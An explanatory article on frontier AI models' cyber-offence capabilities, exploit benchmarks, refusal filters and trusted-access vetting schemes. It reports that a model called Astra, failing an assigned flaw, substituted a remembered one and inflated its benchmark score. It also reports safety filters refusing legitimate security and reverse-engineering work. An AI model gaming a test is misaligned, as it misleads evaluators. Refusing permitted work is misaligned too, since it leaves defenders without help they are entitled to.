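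The rating seems to depend more on exploitation than on reading binaries. In the tests that OpenAI's experts supervised, Astra had the targets' source code. It built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the tested version of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

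Irregular's results are more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI also let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access.

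Remembering known flaws can raise a model's score on these tests too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different old flaw and used that instead.

Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released by then. The tests it names, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and one based on Firefox, use open-source software, so SRE-Bench gives more direct evidence of how well models analyze binaries. An earlier Anthropic assessment shows that finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, since Opus 5 was better than its predecessors at identifying vulnerabilities but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

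AISI tests reverse engineering directly in a set of 95 short tasks that also covers web attacks, cryptography and other skills. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. These averages combine all the skills, so a model could score well without being good at reading binaries. AISI says the tasks cover only some of the abilities a real attack requires.

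AISI also uses these tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving. In February it calculated that the length of cyber tasks leading models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI does not seem to have published a separate trend for binary analysis, so SRE-Bench is the main measure of that skill.

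### Refusals and trusted access

AI companies want defenders to have these abilities and attackers not to, but the two groups often make the same requests. The public version of Astra gave no gradable result for nearly a third of SRE-Bench's binaries, including all the firmware, largely because of refusals. Someone auditing a medical device might well have the same trouble. SC Media reports that Claude Fable's safeguards block cybersecurity requests or pass them to a less powerful model.

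These filters also affect people who aren't analysing binaries. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic left ProgramBench out of its system card for Fable 5 because rebuilding a compiled program triggers the model's cyber filters. OpenAI says it expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with users' work more at launch than it ultimately intends, and that they can interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

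Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic lets it work on vulnerabilities in source code. This helps developers check their own programs but does little for malware analysts, who have no source code to submit.

Trusted-access schemes try to solve the problem by vetting users. In April OpenAI began offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that can reverse engineer binaries, to vetted security professionals (gu-log, *GPT-5.4-Cyber*, 2026). Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos to about 200 organisations. Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's scheme for Astra, is open to organisations and to individuals who verify their identity and turn on extra account security.

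Astra will do much more for vetted users. OpenAI reports that under Daybreak Blue, its scheme for these users, Astra completed 92% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, up from 2.4%, and 76.9% of requests for simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, up from 7.4%. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, many of which presumably go beyond what the scheme is meant to allow. OpenAI describes the scheme mainly in terms of finding and patching vulnerabilities in codebases, so these rates may not apply to malware or firmware.

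Vetting schemes favour people who can prove who they are and what they do. An employee of a large security company can do that easily, but an independent researcher or a volunteer restoring an old game may find it harder. Vetting also fails if an attacker takes over an approved account, a risk OpenAI includes in its planning.

Access controls lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that this finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open models may be further behind on binaries, since GLM-5.2 solved none of those in SRE-Bench.

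If the same gap applied to Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, a comparable open model would appear between January and April 2027. A delay of a few months helps Firefox users, who will have received many updates by then, much more than it helps a hospital whose patient monitors may go years without new firmware.
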